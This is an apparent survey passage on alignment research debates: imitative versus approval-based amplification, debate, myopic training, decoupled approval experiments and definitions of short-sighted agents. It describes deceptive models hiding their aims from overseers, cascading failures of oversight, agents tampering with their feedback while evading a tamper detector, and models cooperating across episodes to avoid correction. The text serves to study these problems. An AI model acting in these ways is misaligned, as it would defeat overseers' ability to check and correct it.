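
### The comparison with debate

Geoffrey Irving's idea of debate trains two copies of a model to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Its inventors meant it to fix the weakness of plain approval, which is that the judge might fall for a bad argument. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to expose that argument.

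Hubinger doubted that this would be enough. A falsehood can be easier to defend than the truth if it offers fewer points to attack or has more rhetorical force. His more basic objection, which holds even if debate works well, was that nobody knows what perfect play looks like. To establish that debate is outer aligned at optimum, someone would have to analyse superhuman players choosing arbitrary strings of text to show to a human. For HCH, one can at least reason about people and how they interact.

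This argument is about which system is easier to analyse, not whether HCH gives better answers. In theory, debate may be more powerful. In his later comparison of proposals, Hubinger cites a proof about debates in which each side can cross-examine earlier copies of the other. If the debaters are strong enough, they can convince a judge with limited time of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. For approval-based amplification, the corresponding class is NP, which contains problems whose solutions the judge can check in full quickly. Hubinger added that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the difference may hardly matter in practice.

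### Harm outside the answer, and safety without ability

One reader claimed that, on Hubinger's definition, no loss function that any model can minimise is outer aligned at optimum. A model that gives perfect answers could be modified to break into the computer's operating system before giving the same answers. The two models map questions to answers identically, so both minimise the loss, even though the modified one is dangerous.

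Hubinger replied that he counted every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output. A break-in is then an output, so the two models are different functions. But this only helps if the loss depends on those channels, and a distance between two pieces of text does not. The reader's other example was a model that mistreats simulated minds during its computation, which need not show up in any output. The reader allowed that a loss that also depends on something besides outputs, such as a penalty on the model's complexity, might avoid the objection.

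Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, avoided thinking about outer alignment this way for a related reason. Arguably the best policy for any loss function is to hack the computer that calculates it, so that it always reports a perfect score. He thought optimal behaviour can be strange in ways that may not matter for real systems. Hubinger was willing to count such a hack as a flaw in the loss function. That is consistent, but it means that no loss function can pass his test without assumptions about the hardware that computes it.

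In another exchange, a reader challenged Hubinger's statement that he saw many good reasons to doubt that HCH would be competitive and few to doubt that it would be aligned. The reader pointed out that anyone can make HCH safe by instructing its members to answer nothing but simple arithmetic, so a claim that HCH is aligned means little until someone says how capable it must be. Hubinger agreed, and said he meant that a tree of actual people with careful instructions is more likely to turn out uncompetitive than misaligned. This weaker claim rests on a guess about how much capability the instructions would remove. Telling people not to run arbitrary programs removes a danger, but it may also remove some of the tree's ability to solve problems that no member understands.

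### Humans who search for approval

A year earlier, William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) had argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that imitation and approval lead to the same answer. Let M₂ be a team of copies of the current model. In Saunders's imitation version, the system samples many possible answers, has M₂ rate each one, and trains the model to output the best. In his reinforcement version, the model proposes an answer, and training changes its probability according to M₂'s rating. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both produce the answer that M₂ rates highest.

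Wei Dai and Shah objected that Saunders's first version isn't imitation. Imitating M₂ would mean asking it the question, recording its answer, and training on that answer. If M₂ searches only a little, out of caution, its imitator should do the same. Hubinger later made the same point and classified both of Saunders's versions as approval-based.

Saunders replied that the imitated human may do anything she likes, including searching all possible answers for the one her assistants rate best. An imitator would copy that search. She can be told to search only a little, but then someone must work out how much searching is safe and whether the system remains capable enough.

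The risk grows with how much she searches. Suppose that one answer in a million is nonsense that would get a perfect rating. A human who samples a thousand answers and keeps the best has about a 0.1% chance of coming across such an answer. If she samples ten million, the chance is over 99.99%. Dai raised the same problem for long training runs, where the system will eventually sample an answer that exploits a flaw in M₂, and training will then make that answer more likely. He suggested choosing at random among the better answers instead of always taking the highest-rated one. Saunders hoped that M₂ could examine answers more thoroughly as the number of samples grew, but he said this still had to be worked out.

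Saunders responded to Hubinger's argument by restating his position. He argued that imitation would differ from approval and debate through details such as an instruction not to search for the text that gets the most approval, and that writing such instructions for a highly capable system could take significant alignment work. Developers can also restrict approval and debate, for example by limiting debaters to quotations from human text or telling a sceptical judge to reject whatever she doesn't understand. He still expected imitation to be safer by default wherever people can break down a problem and solve it without search, and he wanted to use imitation as much as possible. But he feared that many problems, such as finding better ways to break down questions than humans know, can't be solved this way.

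Saunders's point means that the safety of imitation depends on how the people in the tree behave, which the loss function does not specify. The imitation and approval losses are still not equivalent, because an imitator of cautious people is cautious, unlike an approval maximiser.

### When the overseer outgrows the learner

Dai noted that Hubinger's case might leave readers wondering why Christiano and Ought had decided to move from imitation to approval. He summarised their reasons as he understood them, mostly from a September 2019 email conversation with Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders.

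Saunders, and presumably Christiano, thought that approval-based amplification could be outer aligned too, though Saunders had not yet given the others a full argument. Approval also had the practical advantage of making experiments with people easier, because the trees could be smaller and could draw on experts who knew the whole tree. But Saunders leaned towards using imitation where possible.

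Christiano's own reason was that the amplified overseer may become more capable than the model that has to imitate it. Suppose the overseer writes out the product of two eight-digit numbers, and the model is too small to learn multiplication. The model can get the first digits and the last one right, but has to guess the rest. Its closest imitation of the overseer's answer is therefore a wrong number stated with full confidence. "About 3 × 10¹⁵" would be more useful, but a digit-by-digit loss penalises it because the overseer wrote something else. An overseer who rates answers could reward the estimate. Christiano thought imitation would need a rather sophisticated notion of "close" to get the same result.

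Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer could raise the difficulty until the model stopped learning well, then back off and try another approach. No one replied to this point.

The problem also exposes a gap in the formal definition. A reader asked whether a loss should count as aligned only relative to some class of models. Hubinger agreed, and said the class he had used, all functions, was obviously too large. HCH is the best imitator among all functions, but the best imitator that a particular network can represent may be the confident guesser. Approval isn't clearly better, since a persuasive wrong answer may also be easier for a limited model to produce than a correct one.

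In his comments on Saunders's post, Christiano said that he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step. Even when he said "imitation learning", he normally meant methods such as inferring a person's goals from her behaviour and then training a model to pursue them. Hubinger treated such methods as a separate option because their optimum isn't HCH. A model that has learned someone's goals may pursue them in ways that would never have occurred to her, whereas an imitator also copies her methods.

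### Imitation as prediction

A model imitates a person by predicting what she would do and then doing it. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* uses this to point out an inconsistency in Hubinger's later comparison, which rates imitative amplification as probably outer aligned but two purely predictive proposals as probably not.

Hubinger's doubt about prediction came from Christiano's argument about an idealised predictor. This predictor considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Some of those programs might contain agents with their own aims, who predict accurately until a prediction matters to them and then give one that serves those aims. If this possibility counts against prediction, it counts equally against imitation.

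The essay clears both of them by defining "optimal" strictly. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, from November 2020, requires an optimal model to have the lowest possible loss on every data point it ever encounters, including those after training. A model that betrays its users has to give a worse answer somewhere, so it isn't optimal. By the same reasoning, Hubinger held that deception is never a failure of outer alignment.

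This makes the definition consistent, but it also means that knowing optimal imitators are safe gives no protection against treacherous ones, which are non-optimal by definition. That danger becomes entirely a problem for inner alignment. Shah agreed with the reclassification but disliked the definition, because it is often unclear which data a model should be optimal on. Imitating a particular person is one of the easier cases, because one can ask how she would have answered any given question, whereas a model trained on miscellaneous internet text has no such person as a reference.

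Alex Turner rejected the whole approach in *Four usages of loss in AI*, arguing that calling loss functions "aligned" encourages bad habits of thought at best and is nonsensical at worst. He wanted researchers to describe how an agent should think, and then explain why a given loss would produce that kind of thinking. By this standard, a case for using the imitative loss has to explain what training on human answers does to a network, and it is not enough to show that HCH minimises that loss.

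### The comparison of eleven proposals

In May 2020 Hubinger looked beyond the loss function and compared eleven complete plans on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. His ratings are reasoned opinions, not experimental results. Five of the plans are relevant to the choice between imitation and its alternatives.

| Plan | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
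|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Depends on HCH, and so on the people and their instructions | A fixed standard to match may make myopia easier to check | Probably good for reasoning in language, poor for fine motor control | Equal to HCH; fails if important problems don't break into parts |
| Approval-based amplification | Hard to guarantee | Models gain by fooling the overseer, but may also make it stronger | Perhaps better, as judging is easier than producing | Ideas no human would have, or persuasive bad ones |
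| Debate | Depends on whether honesty wins | Debaters inspect each other, but one must argue for what it doesn't believe | Self-play works well in games, but this game needs human judges | Very strong in theory |
| Imitation plus a reinforcement reward | HCH, if training ends on imitation alone | The extra reward pushes against myopia | Richer signal, at the cost of running an environment | Equal to HCH, if training ends on imitation alone |
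| Imitation beside a separate reinforcement agent | HCH, under similar conditions | The imitator's loss stays myopic, but the agent may do harm during training | Few restrictions on the agent, but two models to train | Equal to HCH, under similar conditions |

The last two plans are meant to recover some of what is lost by relying on imitation. One rewards the model when its advice helps the human do well in some environment, then gradually removes this reward. The other trains an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, teaches the imitator to explain and predict what that agent does, and discards the agent before deployment.

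Hubinger was optimistic about training because language models had been successful. Imitative amplification is a language modelling task, so it should benefit from progress in that field. He thought language was rich enough for the most important early uses of advanced AI, such as helping to design the next system. He answered the complaint that imitation treats every example as equally important by saying that developers can select or weight the examples without changing the optimum. He was more guarded in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), where he wasn't sure that imitation would teach a model powerful long-term optimisation, especially if developers were also selecting for myopia.

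For inner alignment, he described two checks that developers could add to imitative amplification. With intermittent oversight, a human working with the previous version of the model inspects the new version each time the imitation target changes. She uses transparency tools, which reveal something of a network's internal workings, and searches for inputs that make it misbehave. With relaxed adversarial training, the inspection becomes part of the loss:

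$$\ell(M) = \ell_{\text{imitate}}(M) + \lambda \cdot P(\text{M behaves catastrophically, as judged by } \mathrm{Amp}(M))$$

Here λ sets how much the inspection counts. Periodic inspection may come only after a model has become deceptive and started to hide it. Continuous training against the overseer's judgement could steer the model away from deception before it starts, but could also teach it to look harmless to the overseer. The overseer also may not be stronger than the model. She is at least as strong as the target that the model imitates, but the model may find a more efficient way of doing what the target does and surpass it. Hubinger thought the method needed some compression of this kind to be practical.

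One reader described how oversight could fail in a cascade. A new model realises that its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide this. The human asks the previous version to help examine the new model, and while helping, the previous version realises the same thing about itself and also decides to hide it. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem. The overseer would have to recognise that a model was going to become deceptive before the model had thought of deception.

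Hubinger proposed checking for something simpler than deception. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said the overseer could rule out a larger, easily recognised set of models that contains all the deceptive ones, as long as enough capable models remain outside it. He favoured ruling out models that pursue reward beyond the current episode, since a myopic model has no incentive to deceive. Asked whether a program could verify myopia or whether that would take human judgement, he said nobody knew yet. He guessed that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but finding out would require better transparency tools and a better definition of myopia.

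## 2020: the dispute over short-sighted training

Hubinger wanted overseers to check models for myopia, and several of the plans he compared also trained the models on a myopic signal. In July 2020 Richard Ngo, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued against such training because it would make agents much harder to train and he could find no clear safety benefit. He meant training with a discount factor of zero, in which an overseer rates each action without waiting for its results. This included imitation, where the rating is how closely the action matches the overseer's own.

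### Two signals, one plan

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognise a good result, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. AlphaGo's developers needed only a rule for determining who had won. Ngo thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to rate every move on its merits. An overseer who can't tell whether an email was a good idea can give it zero reward, then reward the agent when a helpful reply arrives. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Ngo accepted that for plans lasting decades somebody has to forecast the results anyway, because no training run can last that long.

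Proponents of short-sighted training hoped that an agent wouldn't plan for distant effects if training never rewarded it for them. Ngo answered that a useful rating has to take those effects into account, so an agent can earn high ratings by planning for them. Q\*(s, a) is the highest expected return that an agent can still get after taking action a in state s. If the overseer forecasts so well that her approval, M(s, a), equals Q\*(s, a), then an agent trained on her approval and an agent trained on results both do best by choosing the action with the highest Q\*. Any planning that helps one agent find that action also helps the other.

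The equivalence runs in the other direction too. Take any approval function M. An ordinary agent with discount factor γ will rank actions exactly as M does if its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state. In the bathroom renovation, say that γ = 0.9 and that the homeowner gives 9 to re-measuring the walls and 6.4 to ordering the tiles. Her top rating the next day will be 10 if the assistant has re-measured and 6 if it has ordered. The formula gives re-measuring a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and ordering a reward of 6.4 − 0.9 × 6 = 1. A far-sighted agent adds back the discounted value of the next day, recovers 9 and 6.4, and re-measures.

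Alex Turner thought this argument proved too much. The same algebra converts any scoring rule into a reward function, even one that gives each action a random score, and there is no reason to expect an agent that follows random scores to seek power. So we can infer little about how dangerous M is from the existence of an equivalent reward function. The danger depends on how the overseer arrives at her ratings, the subject of Ngo's other main argument.

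Rohin Shah, who defended myopic training, agreed with Ngo that it does not necessarily produce a model that thinks myopically. Carlsmith later went further, arguing that training a model on short episodes designed to induce long-term optimisation makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode.

### A novel with propaganda in it

Ngo imagined an AI that writes bestselling novels. Its developers let it produce only one paragraph at a time, because they think a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone. The AI plans a good novel that is also propaganda in favour of AI, and outputs the first paragraph. To judge whether this is a promising start, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, and so in effect reads the propaganda. It influences her slightly, so she rates the paragraph a little higher than she otherwise would, and training strengthens the AI's habit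 of planning to manipulate her.

She might foresee that the book will contain propaganda without foreseeing the words. But she is supposed to reward paragraphs that lead to a bestseller, and the propaganda may help the book sell. To find out whether it does, she has to examine the propaganda closely enough to understand its effects on readers. Ngo added that most training would happen in simulation, where she might be able to run a copy of the simulation forward and look at the finished book.

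If the overseer's forecast is too vague to reproduce the propaganda, the propaganda can't influence her. Ngo thought that such a forecast would also be too vague to train a capable agent. An overseer who rewards an agent for making particular bolts months before it assembles a rocket must foresee the design in detail. He guessed that engineering plans are more sensitive to small errors than persuasive ones, so a forecast accurate enough for building rockets would probably also be accurate enough to reproduce the propaganda. Much of his argument depends on this comparison, which he supported only with intuition.

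If he is right, any safety in a myopic scheme comes from the overseer's ability to recognise a bad plan. An overseer could use the same ability to assign ordinary rewards.

### Whether approval has to be a forecast

Shah's main defence was that small errors in approval are unlikely to encourage a catastrophe, whereas small errors in a reward function can. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points. Shah said a person rating each action would not have approved of the circling. He largely accepted that a person assigning rewards by hand would have prevented it too, but he thought people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

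Ngo gave the example of an overseer who approves of any action she expects to lead to more berries. He argued that her agent would learn to acquire resources and power, since these lead to more berries. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove when she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo didn't think this gave approval an advantage over reward, because an overseer who can notice a bid for power can also penalise it with a negative reward.

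Turner compared an agent rewarded when he has a fun day with one that needs his approval for each action. He approves an action if he thinks it will lead to fun. He expected the first agent to take over the world to secure its reward. The second would do the same only if a long series of separate approvals combined into one dangerous policy, which he doubted would happen. Ngo replied that the approvals are not really separate, because they are all based on the same forecast.

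Shah and Ngo eventually agreed on where they differed. Shah believed that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and could rate actions in the same way without estimating consequences. Ngo believed that an overseer can't do this when an agent proposes a new strategy. Shah was also relying on amplification or debate to keep the overseer more capable than the agent. He expected myopic training to have little or no advantage if the agent were more capable.

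Hubinger pointed out that the novel example does not apply to imitative amplification. In that method, the overseer never predicts what the model's paragraph will lead to, so she never reads the propaganda. Ngo called this a reasonable point but did not expect imitative amplification to compete with other methods.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, wasn't sure that copying a far-sighted system should count as myopic. He suggested looking at how errors spread. An imitator of HCH is probably fine if HCH's answers to different questions contain unrelated mistakes, but if a mistaken belief about human values near the bottom of the tree affects many answers above it, the result could be as bad as optimising a faulty reward.

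### Optimal policies and learnable ones

Five years later Daniel Filan (2025), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner of Google DeepMind, one of Farquhar's co-authors on MONA, about the novel example. Lindner agreed that a manipulative policy could be optimal under a myopic signal, but thought it more important to ask which policies training is likely to find. Training gradually moves a model towards actions that rate higher than the alternatives. The first step of a manipulative plan tends to look odd to someone who doesn't know the plan, so it rates lower than an honest step and training does not favour it. Lindner thought Ngo's story starts with a model that is already making long-term plans against its overseer.

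Filan responded with a story that needs no such plan, though he admitted it was unrealistic. An AI that makes chemicals accidentally produces one that is slightly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees that she will feel woozy and give a thumbs up, and therefore gives a thumbs up now. Training then favours slightly stronger versions, and each small change earns more approval than the last.

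Lindner accepted the story on its own terms. He thought the problem was that the approval had come to include a reward for the outcome. The same would happen if developers used a perfect simulator or a prediction market to forecast results and asked people to rate only the forecast.

The two of them worked out that this leak is dangerous when an overseer can foresee the high reward at the end of a bad plan but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the plan's first step, and neither will one who foresees both the reward and the dishonest way of getting it. Lindner thought partial foresight was less likely than either of these safe cases, although he accepted that a prediction market could produce it.

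Filan thought it could also arise when an AI hands a task to something else that optimises, such as a program or a company. The overseer can correctly predict that the company will make a profit without foreseeing that it will do so by cheating. Developers could forbid the AI to create optimisers, but Filan observed that even talking to a friend is a bit like creating one. Lindner said that the designer of the approval signal has to avoid this kind of leak, and that he had no general method for this.

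Lindner's reply to Ngo holds only if the overseer's approval does not track the final reward too closely. Ngo would say that an overseer whose approval tracks outcomes so loosely can't train a competitive agent, and Lindner's argument about what training finds does not resolve whether this is true.

### Selection by an outer loop

Lindner also assumed that only an agent's ratings determine how training changes it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, the source of the γ = 0 learners that cooperated with their future selves, shows how a second layer of training can make this assumption false. Developers often train many agents at once and use an outer loop to choose among them. In population-based training, the outer loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the agents with copies of the best-scoring fifth every T steps, and makes random changes to settings such as the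 learning rate.

The test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

An agent gets −½ at every step if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. Cooperation is still a warning sign that the learner isn't myopic, because a myopic learner should defect to get the extra ½ now.

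The policy-gradient learners that defected when they trained alone often cooperated under population-based training with a large population, even though each agent's learning rule was fully myopic. This is because the learning rule compares actions, while the outer loop compares whole agents, and agents with a record of cooperating tend to score better. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations increased cooperation more, since they are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for the outer loop to copy. Cooperation also increased when the outer loop ran at shorter intervals, which gave it more chances to copy.

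Some agents cooperated even at T = 1, when the outer loop considers only one step's reward. As with the Q-learners, an agent's current move is correlated with its previous one, which makes cooperating look rewarding. In a population of five cooperators, each scores 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step, the original defector's previous move was a defection, so it earns −½ and becomes the worst scorer.

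Krueger, Maharaj and Leike therefore suspected two separate causes and tested each alone. They first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a policy gradient to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1, so a longer time horizon is enough to cause it. To test the second suspected cause, the correlation between present and past moves, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. They started each agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting, and 10 of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect.

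They also built a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increases users' interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see are more likely to return. The recommender is trained only to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further and the mix of users change faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. The experiment shows that the choice of training algorithm can increase these changes even when the performance measure stays the same. Because the researchers built the effects into the simulation, it can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change their users.

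The proposed remedy was context swapping. Several agents train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and they rotate through the copies at each step. An agent that makes a sacrifice to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next agent, so the sacrifice doesn't help it in the outer loop's comparison. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level without an outer loop, and none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating. With ten agents and T = 1, however, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

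In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. The copies of the simulation had developed different audiences, so swapping repeatedly gave a recommender users who needed different predictions. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another, which would be hard to guarantee for agents acting in the same world. Developers who keep selecting the model that performed best last month are also running an outer loop, although it is unclear whether this selection is strong enough to matter.

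### Decoupled approval

Ngo's equivalence between approval and reward also assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the feedback. If it can, the two kinds of training may differ sharply. An ordinary agent has a reason to seek out situations where it can raise its own score, while a myopic agent has a reason to raise it only when already in such a situation. Ngo gave this little weight because he thought an agent was very unlikely to alter its training code by accident. An agent that succeeded would probably have intended to, and he wanted to prevent that intention.

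He was nevertheless a co-author of the main experiment on the subject. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to remove the myopic agent's remaining reason to tamper. If a person rates each action before the agent carries it out, the action can't affect its own rating, but the agent has to wait for every rating. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for a rating of the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action.

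Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. Suppose also that it does each half the time. If it always asks about the action it has just taken, working gets a rating of 1 and pressing gets 10, so it learns to press. Under decoupling, the button adds 10 to half of all ratings, whichever action the agent asks about. Working then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and pressing averages 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent learns to work.

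The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of the queried action k, and let c be the amount that tampering adds. The average policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

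The last factor is zero because a policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so tampering drops out of the average update. The two expectations in the last term separate only because the agent draws k independently of the action that caused the tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then opens a door to a large one worth 10. Neural networks trained in advance on the true rewards took the place of human raters. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

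| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL on feedback it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

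Most of the improvement came from switching to myopic approval, before any decoupling. The approval agents pushed the blocks only when they came across them on the way to the apples. The agent with a tamper detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

This is good evidence that a short horizon can help when the danger is a corrupted score, which Ngo had partly accepted. It doesn't test his novel example, because the networks that supplied the approval had learned from correct rewards and the agent had no way to persuade them. The numbers are averages of only two training runs per agent. *REALab* (2020), a companion paper by much of the same team, also concedes that pushing blocks covers a small range of tampering compared with the real world, and that real interactions with people are more closely tied to the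 task.

The proof requires tampering to raise every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues thought this assumption was too strong for many real settings. An agent might persuade its overseer that one action is excellent, which would raise her ratings whenever it asked about that action. They hoped that decoupling would still work if such actions were rare enough during training, but they left the proof to later work. They also expected real agents to choose among broad actions, such as instructions to another system, and a single one could contain an entire tampering scheme.

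### What the overseer gets to see

Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder. She has to rate an action that the agent may never take, so she can't watch what happens next. Uesato and colleagues add that her rating should ideally reflect how well the agent will follow up on the action, not how well a perfect agent would. She would therefore have to adjust her standards as the agent improves, which may not come naturally to people.

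Shah had suggested making the supervisor's job easier by letting her watch a whole sequence of actions before rating each one. Ngo called this semi-myopia and agreed it would help the agent compete. But if the sequence manipulates her into thinking the final state is wonderful, she will rate all the steps that led there highly. Ngo pointed out that an ordinary training algorithm would reinforce the same steps.

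Lindner described the choice as a range from pure imitation to training on final outcomes. Developers move along it by changing how many steps they optimise together, or how much the approval depends on predicted results. He hoped that separating the forecast from the agent would preserve some safety even with detailed predictions. In the chemical example, an overseer who watches a simulation of herself taking the drug and then praising it might become suspicious, whereas one who has already taken it would just praise it. Filan noted that a suspicious overseer may also reject an unusual business plan that would have worked.

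To measure how much short-sighted training limits performance, Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgement of an amateur 5-dan player, well below professional strength, and seeing how much better than its rater the program could become. Lindner liked the idea. He expected such a program to miss some exceptional moves but thought it could still become significantly superhuman with a good enough approval signal, because people can recognise a good move more easily than invent one.

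## 2019 to 2022: attempts to define an agent that thinks short-sightedly

Ngo and Shah were arguing about a training signal, but Hubinger's plan to check trained models for myopia also needed a good definition of short-sighted thinking, which nobody had. Between 2019 and 2022, several researchers tried to find one, mostly by inventing small decision problems and asking what a short-sighted agent would do in them.

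### Optimising some effects and ignoring others

Abram Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, started from the observation that a forecaster with enough influence could fix a wrong forecast of rain by changing either the forecast or the weather. We only want it to change the forecast. Demski used the term "partial agent" for a system that optimises through some of its effects and ignores others, unlike a full agent, which would use all the influence it had.

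Training a model on questions with known answers seems to produce partial agency by default. Suppose a model can answer today's question slightly worse in a way that makes tomorrow's question much easier, so that its total error falls. Training attributes today's error to the parts of the network that did the manipulating, but credits tomorrow's success to whichever parts produced tomorrow's answer, including some that contributed nothing to the manipulation. Demski compares these to parasites because they share the benefit without sharing the penalty. Training may then weaken the manipulative part more than it strengthens it, until that part disappears. Reinforcement learning can preserve the manipulative part because it explicitly tracks how an action helps later.

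Demski saw the same pattern in game theory. A player's strategy x affects her payoff u directly, through her moves, and indirectly, because opponents who know her strategy adjust to it. A symmetric Nash equilibrium x\* satisfies

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\, u(x, x^*)$$

The player optimises the direct effect and treats the indirect effect as fixed. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver could do better by being known to go straight more often, but the equilibrium doesn't account for this.

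This looks unstable, because a selection process that can't detect some channel of influence also can't stop agents from using it, so one might expect full agents to win eventually. Demski's tentative answer was that learning requires repetition. A learner has to get feedback on many attempts at roughly the same thing, which divides its experience into episodes, and effects that cross from one episode to another tend to get no credit. He knew of no learning set-up that clearly rewards full agency. If he is right, some short-sightedness arises by default, and developers don't have to create it with carefully balanced penalties.

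Wei Dai pointed out that a capable model might produce an output that exploits a flaw in the computer and overwrites the stored answer with its own. This would be perfectly short-sighted, because it reduces the model's error on the current question, but it would also change the world to fit the prediction. Demski agreed that myopia is therefore weaker than the one-directional optimisation he had in mind. He also noted that his argument is only about what the training process rewards, so it doesn't rule out a model with long-term aims of its own.

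### A button that costs the next agent

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger assumed that a model cares only about its reward in the current episode, and asked whether it would then act myopically. In their example, an agent chooses in each episode whether to press a button that gives +1 reward in that episode and −10 in the next. They wanted an agent that reliably presses the button, because refraining gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive model does when it behaves well in training.

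The agent's reward this episode depends on its own choice and on what its predecessor did:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | −9 | 1 |
| Agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

The predecessor has already acted, and pressing is better by 1 in both columns, so an agent that considers only what its action causes will press. But the predecessor was the same kind of agent facing the same choice. If the agent concludes that both must make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are −9 for pressing and 0 for refraining, so it refrains.

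This reasoning is called superrationality. The agent still has no interest in its successor, but it refrains because refraining is evidence that its predecessor did too. The agent and its predecessor don't have to be exactly alike. If p is the probability that the predecessor made the same choice, the expected reward is 1 − 10p for pressing and −10(1 − p) for refraining, so refraining is better when p exceeds 0.55.

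In real training, the benefit might be the model's existence, since a version that revealed its aims could cause a large update that replaces them. It might also be a small chance of deployment, if the model values deployment enough.

An agent's uncertainty about its own position can have the same effect. Suppose pressing still gives the agent +1, but now takes 10 from every agent after time step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. An agent that assigns probability q to being past step 1,000 expects 1 − 10q from pressing, so it refrains once q exceeds 10%. Xu and Hubinger call this anthropic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which of several possible observers one is.

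They give a second example with two short-sighted players, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma. In the changed version, there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions before paying them. Alice's payoffs are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates, no swapping | 1 | −1 |
| Alice defects, no swapping | 2 | −1 |
| Alice cooperates, 50% chance of a swap | 1 | 0.5 |
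| Alice defects, 50% chance of a swap | 0.5 | −1 |

Without swapping, Alice gains 1 by defecting if Bob cooperates and loses nothing by defecting if he defects. With swapping, a lone defector is equally likely to get 2 or −1, which averages 0.5, and cooperating is better whatever Bob does. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is stable if the chance of a swap is above one in three. Xu and Hubinger compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will occupy. A model that can't tell training from deployment is in a similar position, and it may behave deceptively if the expected gain exceeds the loss.

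Xu and Hubinger's last example of this type is a counterfactual mugging, in which an agent accepts a loss because being disposed to accept it would help the agent in some other situation. Here the agent can press STOP, which gives it +1 and ends the environment, or DEFERENCE, which gives it -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that already exists seems to have no reason to press DEFERENCE, but it may do so because it could be a simulation that the previous agent is running to decide whether to let it exist. Pressing DEFERENCE would then improve its chance of existing. They add that the previous agent might predict the choice without a simulation. By similar reasoning, a deployed model might keep serving the aims of its earlier versions.

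An agent can also be myopic about a bad goal. For example, it might care only about the present episode and want not to press the button. Any sequence of actions serves some short-term goal, so myopia alone is never enough to show that a model is safe. The most worrying such goal is doing well in training, because a model with that goal would perform excellently in training and still be unsafe. Xu and Hubinger thought this was unlikely in practice because the goal is more complicated than most reasonable training objectives, and because they expected no path to it along which every small step improves performance.

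Most of these failures come from agents that are too clever about their own situation, so Xu and Hubinger listed requirements for a "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would always defect against copies of itself, break deals with agents it can't interact with, and refuse counterfactual muggings. It would never wonder which agent it is, and it would never become or build an agent that lacks these traits. Causal decision theory, which chooses actions by what they cause, meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because an agent using it can see that it would do better as an agent that keeps such deals.

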